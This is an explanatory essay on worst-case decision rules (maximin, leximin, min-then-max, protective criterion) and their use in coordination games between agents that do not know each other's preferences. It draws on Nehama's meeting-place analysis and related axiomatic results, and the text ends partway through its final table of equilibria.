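# Can worst-case decision rules coordinate AI agents that know nothing of each other's goals?

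## What does it mean to know nothing about another agent's goals?

In a coordination game, several agents choose separately, and each does better if their choices match. For example, suppose two software agents must exchange records, but each has to fix a data format beforehand and neither can send the other a message. If they pick the same format, the exchange goes ahead; otherwise, both get nothing. Each agent prefers the format that best suits its own systems, and neither knows which one the other prefers. Human examples of such games in Nehama's *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINTHENMAX Decision Model* (2016) include choosing a meeting place, choosing a cellular company and siting a public facility at shared cost.

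One old answer to the agents' problem is the maximin rule from statistics. An agent following this rule considers the worst outcome each action could have and takes the action whose worst outcome is best. Whether two such agents choose the same format depends on exactly what they don't know.

### Games, types and plans

A *game* consists of players, the *actions* each player can take, and a *payoff* to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how much that player values the outcome. In the format game, an agent might get 2 from a match on its favourite format, 1 from a match on any other and 0 from a mismatch.

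A *type* is one possible version of a player, defined by its preferences. If the counterpart might favour CSV (rows of comma-separated values) or JSON (labelled, nested fields), it has two possible types, although only one is real. A *state* is a full description of what the deciding agent doesn't know and can't control. Here the state is the counterpart's type. With several counterparts, it would be a list of each counterpart's type.

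A *strategy* is a plan with an action for every type of a player, such as "CSV if it favours CSV, JSON if it favours JSON". The plan includes types the player knows it is not, because the other players don't know its type and have to consider what each possible type would do. A *best response* is an action that an agent's decision rule ranks at least as high as any other, given the other players' strategies. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every type's action is a best response.

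"Everybody chooses CSV" and "everybody chooses JSON" are both equilibria of the format game, because an agent that switched alone would no longer match the others. An equilibrium is therefore a pattern that holds once the players expect it, but the definition does not specify how they came to expect it.

The phrase "by its own decision rule" matters because in most of game theory the rule is to maximise expected payoff, which requires probabilities.

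### Risk and complete ignorance

Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, introduces the standard rule with the example of a person who can take a bus or walk to an appointment. The bus is quick in light traffic and disastrously slow in heavy traffic. Walking makes the person slightly late regardless of traffic.

| | Heavy traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | −2 | 1 |
| Walk | −1 | −1 |

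An action's expected payoff is the sum of its payoffs in each state, each multiplied by the probability of that state. If heavy and light traffic are equally likely, the bus has an expected payoff of −0.5 and walking has −1, so the person should take the bus. The bus remains the better choice until the probability of heavy traffic reaches two-thirds.

This is a decision under *risk*, because the person knows the probabilities. Under *complete ignorance*, the person knows which states are possible but has no grounds for assigning them probabilities. *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin, 1979) describes the problem as choice by someone who can't attach a probability distribution to the possible outcomes. The ignorance is "complete" only about probabilities, since the person still knows the list of states and the payoff in each. Someone who didn't know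 that traffic could be heavy would know even less.

Terminology varies between authors, as Bradley warns. Nehama uses "ambiguity", "complete ignorance" and "Knightian uncertainty" to mean the same thing, while Bradley keeps "ambiguity" for the milder case in which a person is only partly ignorant of the probabilities. "Knightian uncertainty" is named after the economist Frank Knight, who separated measurable from unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921.

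Bradley objects to treating all the states as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them, because the advice then depends on how one divides up the states. Suppose the person splits heavy traffic into three states, according to whether an accident, roadworks or a football match caused it. Three of the four states are now bad for the bus, and its average payoff falls from −0.5 to −1.25. Walking becomes the better choice, though nothing about the roads has changed. Types of counterpart are at least as easy to split. It isn't clear whether "favours JSON for its speed" and "favours JSON out of habit" should count as one type or two.

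### Harsanyi's answer: probabilities over types

Early game theory mostly avoided the problem of unknown goals. In *Individual decision making under uncertainty*, a reprint of a 1957 chapter, Luce and Raiffa (2012) explain that the uncertainty in a game comes entirely from not knowing what the other players will decide, and that theorists reduce it by assuming each player knows what the others want.

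Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, dropped the assumption that players know each other's payoffs. His example is a pair of competing firms, neither of which knows the other's costs or financial resources. He saw that this leads to an infinite regress. What firm 1 should do depends on what it believes about firm 2's payoffs, on what it believes firm 2 believes about firm 1's payoffs, and so on without end.

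Harsanyi cut the regress short with an imaginary lottery. Before play begins, chance draws a type for every player from a probability distribution that all the players know. Each player sees its own type and nobody else's. From its own type and the common distribution it works out how likely each type of the other player is, and then it chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. All the layers of belief about belief now follow from a single distribution. (Harsanyi's types are richer than the ones in the format game, since they include a player's information and beliefs as well as its payoffs.)

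In the format game, suppose an agent favours CSV and expects each type of counterpart to choose its own favourite. Let *p* be the probability that the counterpart favours JSON. Choosing CSV has an expected payoff of 2(1 − *p*) and choosing JSON has an expected payoff of *p*, so the agent should choose JSON when *p* is above two-thirds and CSV when it is below. Without *p*, the agent still knows every payoff and every possible type, but it can't calculate these expected payoffs and so has no way to weigh a possible 2 against a possible 1.

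Harsanyi assumed, without arguing for it, that each player assigns subjective probabilities to whatever it doesn't know, and he called this the "Bayesian hypothesis". It is easy to accept for firms in an established industry, but harder for two agents that meet once, with no record of earlier meetings and no idea who built the other or for what purpose. The statistician Abraham Wald had a similar worry about experiments. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), he observed that in many problems one cannot postulate a prior distribution (the probabilities one starts from before seeing any data), and that where a prior does exist, the experimenter usually doesn't know it.

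### Type ambiguity

*Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (Nehama 2017), the shorter published version of the 2016 paper, keeps most of Harsanyi's construction but removes the probability distribution over types. The result is a game with *type ambiguity*, which has a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a finite set of states. Each state is a list of types, one per player.

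1. Nature fixes a state, arbitrarily. No lottery with known odds lies behind it.
2. Each player learns its own type and nothing more.
3. All players act at the same time.
4. Each player receives the payoff that belongs to that combination of types and actions.

All the players know these rules and know that the others know them. So an agent knows that its counterpart's type belongs to a certain set, but it has no prior over the set and no information to build one from. Each agent learns its own type before deciding, and each type decides separately.

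This assumption is deliberately extreme. Nehama says that players who have information from which to form a belief should use it, and that expected payoff is then the better tool. The defence is that many real situations are closer to having no belief than to having a precise one. Nehama also offers another reading, in which the player does have probabilities but is so averse to risk that only the worst case counts. Nehama concedes that there is no reasonable way to define how a player updates on new information when the player has only a set of possible types, without probabilities. The model therefore fits a single simultaneous choice much better than repeated interaction.

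### The maximin rule

Write *u*(*a*, *ω*) for the payoff of action *a* in state *ω*. An agent that follows the maximin rule strictly prefers action *a* to action *b* when

min *u*(*a*, *ω*) > min *u*(*b*, *ω*),

where each minimum runs over all the possible states. The agent then takes an action that no other action beats in this comparison. In the bus table the worst payoff from the bus is −2 and the worst from walking is −1, so the agent walks.

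Wald applied the same idea to losses instead of gains, minimising the largest loss, and called the result a *minimax* solution. He thought it was generally reasonable when no prior exists or the experimenter doesn't know the prior. Although the rule uses no prior, he showed that under general conditions a minimax solution is also the best choice for someone who holds the *least favourable* prior, the one under which even the best available choice does as badly as possible. In the bus example, any prior that puts heavy traffic at two-thirds or more is least favourable, and walking is a best choice under all of them.

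Maximin is attractive partly because it uses only the order of the outcomes, so an agent can apply it without deciding whether a match on CSV is twice as good as a match on JSON or only slightly better. But it ignores almost everything else. Bradley points out that if the bus in light traffic were worth 1,000 instead of 1, a person using maximin would still walk.

That complaint is about excessive caution, but the more pressing problem in coordination games is that the rule often gives no basis for choosing. Suppose the agent that favours CSV now has XML (an older format with labelled fields) among its options, and each type of counterpart again chooses its own favourite.

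| The agent's choice | Counterpart favours and chooses CSV | Counterpart favours and chooses JSON | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSV | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| JSON | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| XML | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs for CSV and JSON come from Nehama's example, in which Alice chooses between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert without knowing which one Bob will attend. All three actions can end in a mismatch, so each has a worst payoff of 0 and maximin ranks them equally, even though XML can't produce a match in either state. In a similar traffic example from Bradley, driving a car is at least as good as taking the bus in every state and better in one, but maximin ranks the two equally because their worst outcomes are the same.

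The ties are a serious problem for equilibrium because they let many senseless plans qualify. An equilibrium requires only that no type gains by switching, and an agent that ranks all its actions equally never gains by switching. Nehama therefore calls the rule "too coarse" for these games, and illustrates the problem with a street that has four possible meeting places. Two other rules break the ties with a further comparison. The leximin rule compares the second-worst outcomes, and so on upwards, while the min-then-max rule compares the best outcomes.

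An agent that may randomise could avoid this tie without a new rule by choosing CSV with probability one-third and JSON with probability two-thirds, which has an expected payoff of two-thirds against either type. But this requires the sizes of the payoffs to be meaningful, and maximin was appealing partly because it needs only their order. In Nehama's coordination games, the players only rank the outcomes, and the equilibria studied are those in which each type chooses without randomising.

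### Ignorance of goals and ignorance of actions

Each column of the format table gives what the counterpart wants and what it does. The agent didn't know which column was the true one, but it did know that each type chooses its favourite. Ignorance works the same way in Nehama's equilibria, where the states are types and the actions follow from the types once the strategies are fixed. But an agent can know what its counterpart wants without knowing what it will do, or the reverse.

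Suppose the agent knows that its counterpart favours JSON. This is the classical case that Luce and Raiffa describe, in which desires are known but decisions are not. The agent still can't be sure of a match, because matching on either format is an equilibrium, and the counterpart may choose CSV in the hope that the agent will choose its own favourite.

Now suppose that the agent doesn't know what the counterpart wants but knows that every type will choose CSV, perhaps because a published standard says to. CSV then has a payoff of 2 in every state and the other formats have 0, so maximin picks CSV without a tie. Not knowing the counterpart's goals doesn't lower the agent's payoff here, and it matters only when different types would act differently.

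An agent may also know neither the counterpart's goals nor its plan. It then needs a column for every format the counterpart could choose for any reason, including XML. The worst payoff for each choice is still 0, so plain maximin still ranks them all equally. But XML could now work, since the counterpart might choose it too, and a rule that breaks ties by looking beyond the worst outcome now has different payoffs to compare.

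## How do the refined rules break the ties that maximin leaves?

Leximin and min-then-max both start by comparing worst outcomes, as maximin does, and compare other outcomes only when the worst ones are equal, as they were for CSV, JSON and XML.

### Both rules on one table

To apply leximin, an agent sorts the payoffs of each action from worst to best. Write *a*(1) ≤ *a*(2) ≤ … ≤ *a*(*n*) for the sorted payoffs of action *a* over *n* states. The agent strictly prefers *a* to *b* when there is a position *k* such that

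*a*(*i*) = *b*(*i*) for every *i* < *k*, and *a*(*k*) > *b*(*k*).

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, describe the same rule as a count. The agent counts the states in which each action gives the lowest payoff and prefers the action with fewer such states. If the counts are equal, it moves on to the next-lowest payoff. In their example, the agent prefers payoffs of (30, 60, 10, 50) to (30, 10, 70, 10) because the first has one 10 and the second has two.

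Under min-then-max, the agent strictly prefers *a* to *b* when

min *a* > min *b*, or min *a* = min *b* and max *a* > max *b*.

In the format game with two types of counterpart, both rules choose CSV because the worst payoffs tie at 0 and CSV's other payoff is 2 rather than 1. The rules always agree when there are only two states, because the second-worst outcome is then also the best. With a third state, they can disagree. Suppose the counterpart has three possible types and software can partly convert some formats into others, so a mismatch may still have some value.

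| The agent's choice | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Sorted payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSV | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1, 1, 6 |
| JSON | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1, 3, 4 |
| XML | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0, 9, 9 |

All three rules reject XML because its worst payoff is 0, while CSV and JSON each have a worst payoff of 1 and so tie under maximin. Leximin compares their second-worst payoffs and picks JSON, which has 3 to CSV's 1. Min-then-max compares their best payoffs and picks CSV, which has 6 to JSON's 4. Neither refined rule overturns a strict preference of maximin, so XML's two payoffs of 9 don't affect the choice.

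### Five requirements that no rule can meet together

Theorists usually argue for such rules using *axioms*, which are general requirements on how an agent should choose. Five axioms matter here.

- *Ordering*: the agent can compare any two actions, its preferences and its ties are both transitive, and the comparison of two actions doesn't depend on what else is available.
- *Weak dominance*: the agent never ranks an action below another that it matches or beats in every state.
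- *Symmetry*: relabelling the states changes nothing.
- *Merging duplicate states*: if two states give the same outcome as each other under every action, treating them as one state changes nothing.
- *Admissibility*: the agent never chooses an action that another one matches in every state and beats in at least one.

Weak dominance allows a tie where admissibility requires a strict preference. Symmetry reflects having no reason to think one state more likely than another, and Nehama points out that symmetry excludes every expected-payoff rule except the one that gives all states equal probability. Merging excludes that rule too, for the reason Bradley's split traffic states illustrated. Maskin thinks merging captures complete ignorance better than any other property, since someone who knows nothing about probabilities shouldn't care how finely a description divides the possibilities.

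Each requirement looks reasonable, but they contradict one another. Take two actions with payoffs (0, 0, 5) and (0, 5, 5).

1. By symmetry, the agent can reorder the second action as (5, 5, 0) without making it better or worse.
2. The comparison is now between (0, 0, 5) and (5, 5, 0). The first two states are duplicates, since each gives 0 under one action and 5 under the other. Merging them leaves (0, 5) and (5, 0).
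3. These are the same payoffs with the labels swapped, so by symmetry the two actions tie.

Admissibility requires the agent to prefer (0, 5, 5) to (0, 0, 5), because it is never worse and is better in the second state. Therefore, no rule can satisfy ordering, symmetry, merging and admissibility together.

The payoffs (0, 3, 5) lie between (0, 0, 5) and (0, 5, 5) in every state, so by weak dominance the action can't rank below the first or above the second. Since those two tie, (0, 3, 5) ties with both. The same argument shows that any two actions with the same worst and best outcomes tie, whatever their other outcomes are.

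This is the core of a theorem by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz. As Maskin restates it, a rule satisfies ordering, weak dominance, symmetry and merging exactly when it ranks actions only by their worst and best outcomes, and never ranks an action lower because its worst or best outcome is better. Maximin and min-then-max both belong to this family. Another member, named after Hurwicz, scores each action by α times its best payoff plus (1 − α) times its worst, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures optimism. If the number of actions is finite and α is positive but small enough, differences in the best payoff never outweigh differences in the worst, so Hurwicz's rule makes the same choices as min-then-max.

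Leximin looks at the middle outcomes, so it must break one of the four axioms. The one it breaks is merging.

### Alice, Bach and a football team

Nehama's objection to leximin comes from the concert example. Alice gets 2 if she and Bob both go to Bach, 1 if they both go to Stravinsky, and 0 if they go to different concerts, so under leximin she chooses Bach.

Now suppose Alice realises that she doesn't know which football team the Stravinsky-loving Bob supports. She splits that type in two.

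| Alice's choice | Bob goes to Bach | Bob goes to Stravinsky, supports team 1 | Bob goes to Stravinsky, supports team 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The sorted payoffs are now (0, 0, 2) for Bach and (0, 1, 1) for Stravinsky, so Alice chooses Stravinsky under leximin. Under min-then-max, she chooses Bach in both tables. Football affects neither where Bob goes nor what Alice enjoys, and Nehama concludes that a rule whose result changes in this way is ill-defined as a model of a rational player.

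The same flip can happen with other numbers. If *m* types of Bob go to Bach and *k* go to Stravinsky, then going to Bach gives Alice *k* zeros and going to Stravinsky gives her *m*. Leximin compares the zeros first, so Alice goes to Stravinsky whenever *k* is larger than *m*, even if meeting Bob at Bach is worth 1,000 to her. Her choice therefore depends on how many descriptions of Bob she happened to list for each concert.

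Merging all the duplicates before applying leximin would repair this but violate ordering, because whether two states are duplicates depends on which actions are available. Suppose Alice could also go to a match played by team 1, with payoffs (−1, 0, −1), because she dislikes football and finds it bearable only with a fan. She would never go, since its worst payoff is −1. But the match has different payoffs in the last two states, so they are no longer duplicates and she can't merge them. Under leximin she then chooses Stravinsky again, so adding the match has reversed her choice between the other two options.

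A defender of leximin could exclude Bob's football team by defining types only by preferences about concerts, but this wouldn't remove every duplicate. If there were also a jazz concert, a Bob who ranks Stravinsky, Bach, jazz and a Bob who ranks Stravinsky, jazz, Bach would be different types under this definition. Both might still go to Stravinsky, so they would be duplicates from Alice's point of view.

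### Min-then-max as the finest refinement

Nehama argues for min-then-max by proving that it is the *finest* refinement of maximin that satisfies weak dominance, symmetry and merging. That is, whenever any such refinement strictly prefers one action to another, min-then-max does too.

Suppose some rule in the family strictly prefers *a* to *b*. That rule refines maximin, so *b* can't have the better worst outcome. If *a* has the better worst outcome, min-then-max also prefers *a*. If the worst outcomes are equal, the preference must depend on the best outcomes, by the worst-and-best result. If *b*'s best outcome were at least as good as *a*'s, weak dominance would prevent the rule from ranking *b* lower. So *a* has the better best outcome, and min-then-max again prefers *a*.

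An equilibrium under min-then-max is therefore also an equilibrium under every other rule in the family, because a player with no reason to switch under the finest rule has none under a coarser one. Nehama takes this to mean that an outsider could propose such an equilibrium to the players without knowing how each of them breaks ties.

The theorem gives no reason to start from maximin, and it covers leximin only by excluding it at the outset. Maskin showed that plain maximin is the only rule that combines ordering, symmetry and merging with four further properties: it prefers an action that is strictly better in every state, it uses only the order of outcomes, it doesn't always choose as if the best outcome will occur, and it is continuous. *Continuity* means that if an action remains optimal while payoffs shift gradually towards a limit, it is still optimal at the limit. Min-then-max loses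 this property by being stricter than maximin, and leximin lacks it too. An agent following either refined rule prefers a certain 0.01 to a gamble between 0 and 100, and would still prefer a certain 0.0001, but it switches to the gamble when the certain payoff is 0. Relatedly, Nehama notes that no single score per action can represent min-then-max, so an agent can follow the rule only by comparing actions with each other.

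Min-then-max also leaves some ties that seem indefensible. It ranks (0, 0, 5) and (0, 3, 5) equally, so an agent following it may pick the first, although the second is at least as good in every state and better in the middle one. The agent could add a final check that discards any tied action that another one dominates. Ties would then no longer be transitive, because (0, 3, 5) would beat (0, 0, 5) while both still tied with (5, 0, 0). This seems a mild defect for an agent that only has to pick something, because its strict preferences would remain transitive and so never form a cycle.

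### The case for leximin

Leximin never chooses a dominated action. If *a* does at least as well as *b* in every case and better in at least one, then *a*'s sorted list is at least as high at every position and higher in at least one, so leximin ranks *a* above *b*.

Leximin also ignores states in which the choice makes no difference. Suppose the format game has a third type of counterpart, which accepts any format and pays a bonus, so that the agent gets 3 whatever it does. The payoffs become (2, 0, 3) for CSV, (0, 1, 3) for JSON and (0, 0, 3) for XML. Every action now has a worst payoff of 0 and a best payoff of 3, so min-then-max no longer breaks the tie. It ranks XML equal to the other two, even though XML still can't produce a match with either of the first two types. Leximin compares the sorted payoffs (0, 2, 3), (0, 1, 3) and (0, 0, 3), and picks CSV as before.

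Maskin used these advantages to characterise leximin. He dropped merging and kept ordering, symmetry and admissibility. He then added two requirements, that states in which all actions have the same outcome don't affect the choice, and that only the order of outcomes matters. The only rules that satisfy all of these are leximin and its mirror image, which compares the best outcomes first and works downwards. If we also require that the agent doesn't always choose as if the best outcome will occur, only leximin remains.

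The result requires the agent to distinguish infinitely many levels of outcome, but the basic format game has only three: a match on the favourite, another match, and no match. Maskin gives a counterexample with three levels, a rule that follows leximin nearly everywhere but prefers (0, 2, 2) to (1, 1, 1). To exclude such rules, he brings back a weak form of merging, which applies only when no outcome of one action is equal in value to any outcome of another. Leximin satisfies this weak form because two such actions always have different worst outcomes, so leximin ranks them at the first step, where duplicates have no effect. The weak form doesn't apply to the concert example, because the two actions share the outcome 0.

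Maskin's proof treats each state as a person and each action as a policy affecting everyone. Symmetry then means that names don't matter, and admissibility means preferring a policy that helps someone and harms nobody. Leximin's refusal to merge states is plainly right when the states are people, because two people who fare equally badly are still two people. It is much less clear that two descriptions of Bob should count separately, because at most one of them is true. This seems to me the weakest point in the case for leximin as a rule for ignorance, though it may be a good rule for fairness.

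### A third way out: the protective criterion

Both refined rules keep ordering, so each has to give up merging or admissibility. The *protective criterion* instead keeps merging and admissibility and gives up part of ordering. To compare two actions, the agent deletes every state in which they have the same payoff, then applies maximin to the remaining states. *Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion* (Barberà and Jackson, 1988) compares this rule with maximin and leximin.

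Discrimin ignores the states where two actions have equal payoffs and compares their lowest payoffs in the remaining states. Between (0, 0, 5) and (0, 3, 5), only the middle state remains, so the second action wins by 3 to 0. Duplicating a state doesn't affect the result, because it can't change a minimum. The rule's weakness is that ties aren't transitive. *Conjoint axiomatization of Min, DiscriMin and LexiMin* (Fortemps and Pirlot, 2004) gives an example whose payoffs, in whole numbers, are (8, 4), (4, 5) and (5, 4). The first action ties with the second, and the second with the third, because the lowest payoff on each side is 4. But the first beats the third, because they differ only in the first state, where their payoffs are 8 and 5.

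| Rule | Ordering | Merging | Admissibility | Ignores states where all actions pay the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Min-then-max | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Leximin | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protective criterion | Only in part | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance*, Congar and Maniquet found that only three rules meet their conditions: the protective criterion, its optimistic mirror image, and a neutral combination of the two. They required strict preferences to be transitive, but not indifference. They also required a strong form of dominance, merging, that the scale of the payoffs not matter, and that states in which two actions have the same payoff not affect their comparison.

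The protective criterion rules out a concert that no type of Bob attends, but it can't choose for Alice between Bach and Stravinsky, each of which some type attends. Their payoffs differ in every state and each has a lowest payoff of 0, so they tie, with or without the football teams. Fortemps and Pirlot show that leximin refines the protective criterion, which refines maximin. The additional choices leximin makes include the one between Bach and Stravinsky, but that choice depends on how Alice lists the types.

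### Does leximin hide a belief?

In *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, Kambhampati (2026) defends leximin by showing that it can be described in terms of beliefs. The paper is about a designer who sets the rules of a sale or a public project without knowing the participants' types, but its general results apply to any choice with finitely many states.

The refined rules use an *ordered list of beliefs*, or lexicographic probability system. The agent computes each action's expected payoff under the first belief. If two actions tie, it compares their expected payoffs under the second belief, and so on. Blume and colleagues explain that game theorists arrived at such lists through a puzzle about events with probability zero. A player who is certain that something won't happen still needs a sensible plan in case it does, and can use a second belief to form one.

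Kambhampati places three increasingly strict conditions on the list.

- If the first belief gives positive probability only to the types that are worst for the chosen action, the optimal actions are those that maximin selects.
- If, in addition, every type has positive probability somewhere on the list, the optimal actions are maximin choices that are also admissible.
- If types that are worse for the chosen action always appear earlier than types that are better for it, the list is *strongly adversarial*, and the optimal actions are the leximin choices.

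These equivalences hold when there are finitely many basic actions and the agent may randomise among them. With infinitely many actions, the second condition still guarantees an admissible maximin choice and the third a leximin choice, but some of these choices may not come from any list.

The beliefs on such a list are extreme. With three types, ordinary probabilities of 1 − *r*, *r*(1 − *s*) and *rs* approximate the list "type 1, then type 2, then type 3" when *r* and *s* are close to zero. If both are 0.01, the probabilities are 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001. As *r* and *s* shrink, the leximin choice eventually has a higher expected payoff than any given action that isn't optimal for the list.

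The result also narrows Nehama's objection. A belief can divide one type's probability between two subtypes without changing any expected payoff, so splitting a type doesn't change which choices a strongly adversarial list supports. An agent that can randomise among finitely many actions, and whose payoffs are meaningful numbers, therefore makes the same leximin choice before and after the split. Alice chooses the mix that evened out the payoffs in the format game, here one-third Bach and two-thirds Stravinsky, however many football teams there are.

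Nehama's general model also lets players randomise and treats the sizes of their payoffs as meaningful. But the objection concerns an Alice who picks one concert outright, as players do in the coordination equilibria that Nehama studies, and the belief-based description doesn't fit her. Before the split, leximin had her choose Bach. The worst type for that choice is the Bob who goes to Stravinsky, so the first belief would have to be certainty that Bob is this type, and anyone certain of that would go to Stravinsky.

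Where the description does fit, an observer couldn't tell from a single choice whether the agent has no beliefs or expects the worst with near certainty. That is some reason to call leximin a belief in disguise. But the supposed belief follows from the agent's own payoffs and its chosen action. Unlike an ordinary belief about a counterpart, a strongly adversarial list can reverse when the agent's interests change. A seller who earns more from keen buyers would put indifferent buyers first, and a rival who loses when buyers are keen would put keen buyers first, though both face the same people and know the same facts. Kambhampati likewise treats the imagined opponent that picks the types as a device for understanding the designer's attitude to uncertainty. So the list is better read as a description of the agent's caution, and it gives no evidence about what the counterpart is like.

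### When leximin is efficient and when it isn't

An outcome is *efficient* here if it maximizes the total gain to everyone involved. Kambhampati asked whether a profit-seeking designer who follows leximin would choose efficient rules, and the answer depends on what is for sale.

In one of the paper's examples, a seller offers a menu of qualities to a single buyer. A buyer of type *t* values quality *q* at *tq*, and producing it costs *q*²/2, so the efficient quality for type *t* is *t*. Suppose the possible types are 1, 2 and 3. If the seller offers the efficient qualities, it can charge the low buyer 1, the item's full value to that buyer. It can charge the middle buyer only 3 for an item worth 4, because that buyer would gain 1 by buying the low item instead. By the same reasoning, it can charge the high buyer 6.

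The seller could instead cut the middle quality to 1. That makes the middle item less tempting to the high buyer, who will now pay 7.

| Menu of qualities | Profit from low buyer | Profit from middle buyer | Profit from high buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (efficient) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1, 1, 3 (middle quality cut) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Maximin ties the two menus, and neither dominates the other, so admissibility doesn't break the tie. Leximin picks the efficient menu because its second-worst profit is 1, against 0.5 for the other. Kambhampati proves that this holds generally in the model: the only menu supported by a strongly adversarial list gives every type its efficient quality, at the highest prices that allow this. Sellers who maximise expected profit often cut quality for lower types so they can charge higher types more, but the leximin seller never does, because it gives absolute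 priority to the buyers who bring in the least profit. Min-then-max, which the paper doesn't consider, would pick the other menu because its highest profit is 2.5, against 1.5 for the efficient one.

The result for single-item auctions is similar. Under the strongly adversarial condition, the auctioneer always sells to a bidder with the highest value. If several bidders tie below the highest possible value, each must have the same chance of winning. As the gaps between possible values shrink, the payments approach those of a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. A seller with a prior may do better on average by sometimes withholding the item or passing over the bidder with the highest value, but both practices waste some of the possible gain.

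Public goods reverse the result. Suppose a firm can build something that three residents would all use. Each resident values it at 1 or 0, and it costs 1.5, so building is efficient if at least two of them value it. The firm can't charge anyone more than the good is worth to them, and it must give everyone a reason to report their value truthfully. If the firm followed the efficient plan and all three valued the good, any one of them could claim not to, pay nothing, and still get it. The firm therefore couldn't charge any of them, and it would lose 1.5.

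To collect money, the firm has to make each report matter. Under Kambhampati's formula, it builds for certain when all three residents value the good, and with probability 3/7 when exactly two do. Its expected profit is then 3/14 in both cases, but when exactly two residents value the good, it fails to build more than half the time, even though they want the good enough to justify the cost.

The results differ because different types are worst for the designer. In the sale and the auction, a designer with an efficient plan earns least from the people with the lowest values, so protecting the worst case means serving them well. With the public good, the designer can earn least from an efficient plan when everyone has a high value, and protecting that case means building less often in all the others. The waste grows with the number of people. If the cost is 0.5 per resident and there are 100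 residents, building is efficient once more than 50 of them value the good. But if 90 do, the leximin firm builds with a probability of at most about one in a thousand.

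## Do agents meet when they know how each possible counterpart would act?

Nehama analyses coordination games in which each player knows where every possible counterpart would go, but not which of them is real. The main example is choosing a meeting place. Each player ranks the places without ties, prefers a meeting anywhere to no meeting, and doesn't care where it ends up if it meets nobody. With more than two players, each wants above all to meet as many others as possible, and uses its ranking of places only to choose between equally large meetings.

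### A street with four meeting places

Nehama's example is a straight street with four places, LL, L, R and RR, from left to right. The gaps between neighbouring places are 10, 9 and 8. Two players each start at one of the four places and choose at the same time where to go. Each knows its own starting point but not the other's, and prefers to meet closer to its own start. A player's type is its starting point, which determines how it ranks the meeting places.

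| Starting point | Ranking of meeting places, with walking distance |
|---|---|
| LL | LL (0), L (10), R (19), RR (27) |
| L | L (0), R (9), LL (10), RR (17) |
| R | R (0), RR (8), L (9), LL (19) |
| RR | RR (0), R (8), L (17), LL (27) |

A plan gives a destination for each of the four starting points. Each player therefore has 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 plans, and there are 65,536 pairs of plans.

### Plain maximin excludes almost nothing

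Suppose player 1 goes to LL from some starting points and to RR from the others. Wherever player 2 goes, it might miss player 1, so maximin ranks all four places equally and every plan is a best response for player 2.

Some odd plans therefore qualify as equilibria. In one of Nehama's examples, each player walks to whichever of LL and RR is farther away. If player 1 goes only to LL or L and player 2 goes only to R or RR, they never meet, wherever they start, yet under maximin neither player gains by changing its destination.

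Nehama shows that a pair of plans is a maximin equilibrium if and only if both players always go to the same single place or each player's plan uses at least two places. Of the 256 plans, 252 use at least two places, which gives 252 × 252 = 63,504 pairs. In four more pairs, both players always go to the same single place, so 63,508 of the 65,536 possible pairs (96.906%) are maximin equilibria.

For *n* players, *m* places and at least *t* types per player, Nehama proves that the share of equilibria is always greater than

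(1 − 1/*m*^(*t*−1))^*n*.

On the street this bound is (63/64)², or 96.899%. It rises towards 100% as the number of types grows, so maximin excludes less when the players know little about each other.

### Which sets of places can be equilibria under min-then-max?

The *meeting set* of an equilibrium is the set of all places that any type of any player goes to. Nehama proves that a set of places is the meeting set of a min-then-max equilibrium exactly when, for every place in the set, each player has at least one type that prefers it to all the others in the set. Each such set has only one min-then-max equilibrium, in which every type goes to its favourite place in the set.

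With two players, the proof runs as follows.

1. Suppose the players use at least two places between them. If player 1 went to the same place from every starting point, player 2 could be sure of a meeting by going there too, and all its types would do so. The players would then be using only one place. So player 1 must use at least two places, and so must player 2.
2. Neither player can now be sure of a meeting, so every place has the same worst outcome and the players compare best outcomes. A place that some type of the counterpart goes to offers a possible meeting, and any other place offers none. Each type therefore chooses its favourite among the places that the counterpart uses.
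3. Player 1 thus uses only places that player 2 uses, and player 2 uses only places that player 1 uses. They use the same set, and each type goes to its favourite place in it. If none of a player's types favoured some place, that player would never go there, so every place must pass the test.

Conversely, if a set passes the test and every agent goes to its favourite place in the set, no agent can improve either its worst or its best possible outcome by going elsewhere.

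With more players, the best that can happen at a place is to meet everyone else who might go there. All players must then settle on the same set of places. Suppose instead that Ann sometimes goes to the park and never to the museum, while Ben sometimes goes to the museum. Ann is willing to go to the park, so at least as many of the other players might go there as to the museum. Ben counts Ann as a possible visitor to the park and doesn't count himself at the museum, so he could meet more players at the park, even if he sometimes goes there too. He would therefore never choose the museum, which contradicts the assumption.

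On the street, all 15 possible sets of places pass the test and are therefore equilibria, because the player who starts at a place always likes it best. The table shows who goes where in each equilibrium and how many of the 16 pairs of starting points lead to a meeting.

| Meeting set | Where each starting point leads | Pairs that meet |
|---|---|---|
| {LL} | all to LL | 16/16 |
| {L} | all to L | 16/16 |
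| {R} | all to R | 16/16 |
| {RR} | all to RR | 16/16 |
| {LL, L} | LL to LL; L, R and RR to L | 10/16 |
| {LL, R} | LL to LL; L, R and RR to R | 10/16 |
| {LL, RR} | LL and L to LL; R and RR to RR | 8/16 |
| {L, R} | LL and L to L; R and RR to R | 8/16 |
| {L, RR} | LL and L to L; R and RR to RR | 8/16 |
| {R, RR} | LL, L and R to R; RR to RR | 10/16 |
| {LL, L, R} | LL to LL; L to L; R and RR to R | 6/16 |
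| {LL, L, RR} | LL to LL; L to L; R and RR to RR | 6/16 |
| {LL, R, RR} | LL to LL; L and R to R; RR to RR | 6/16 |
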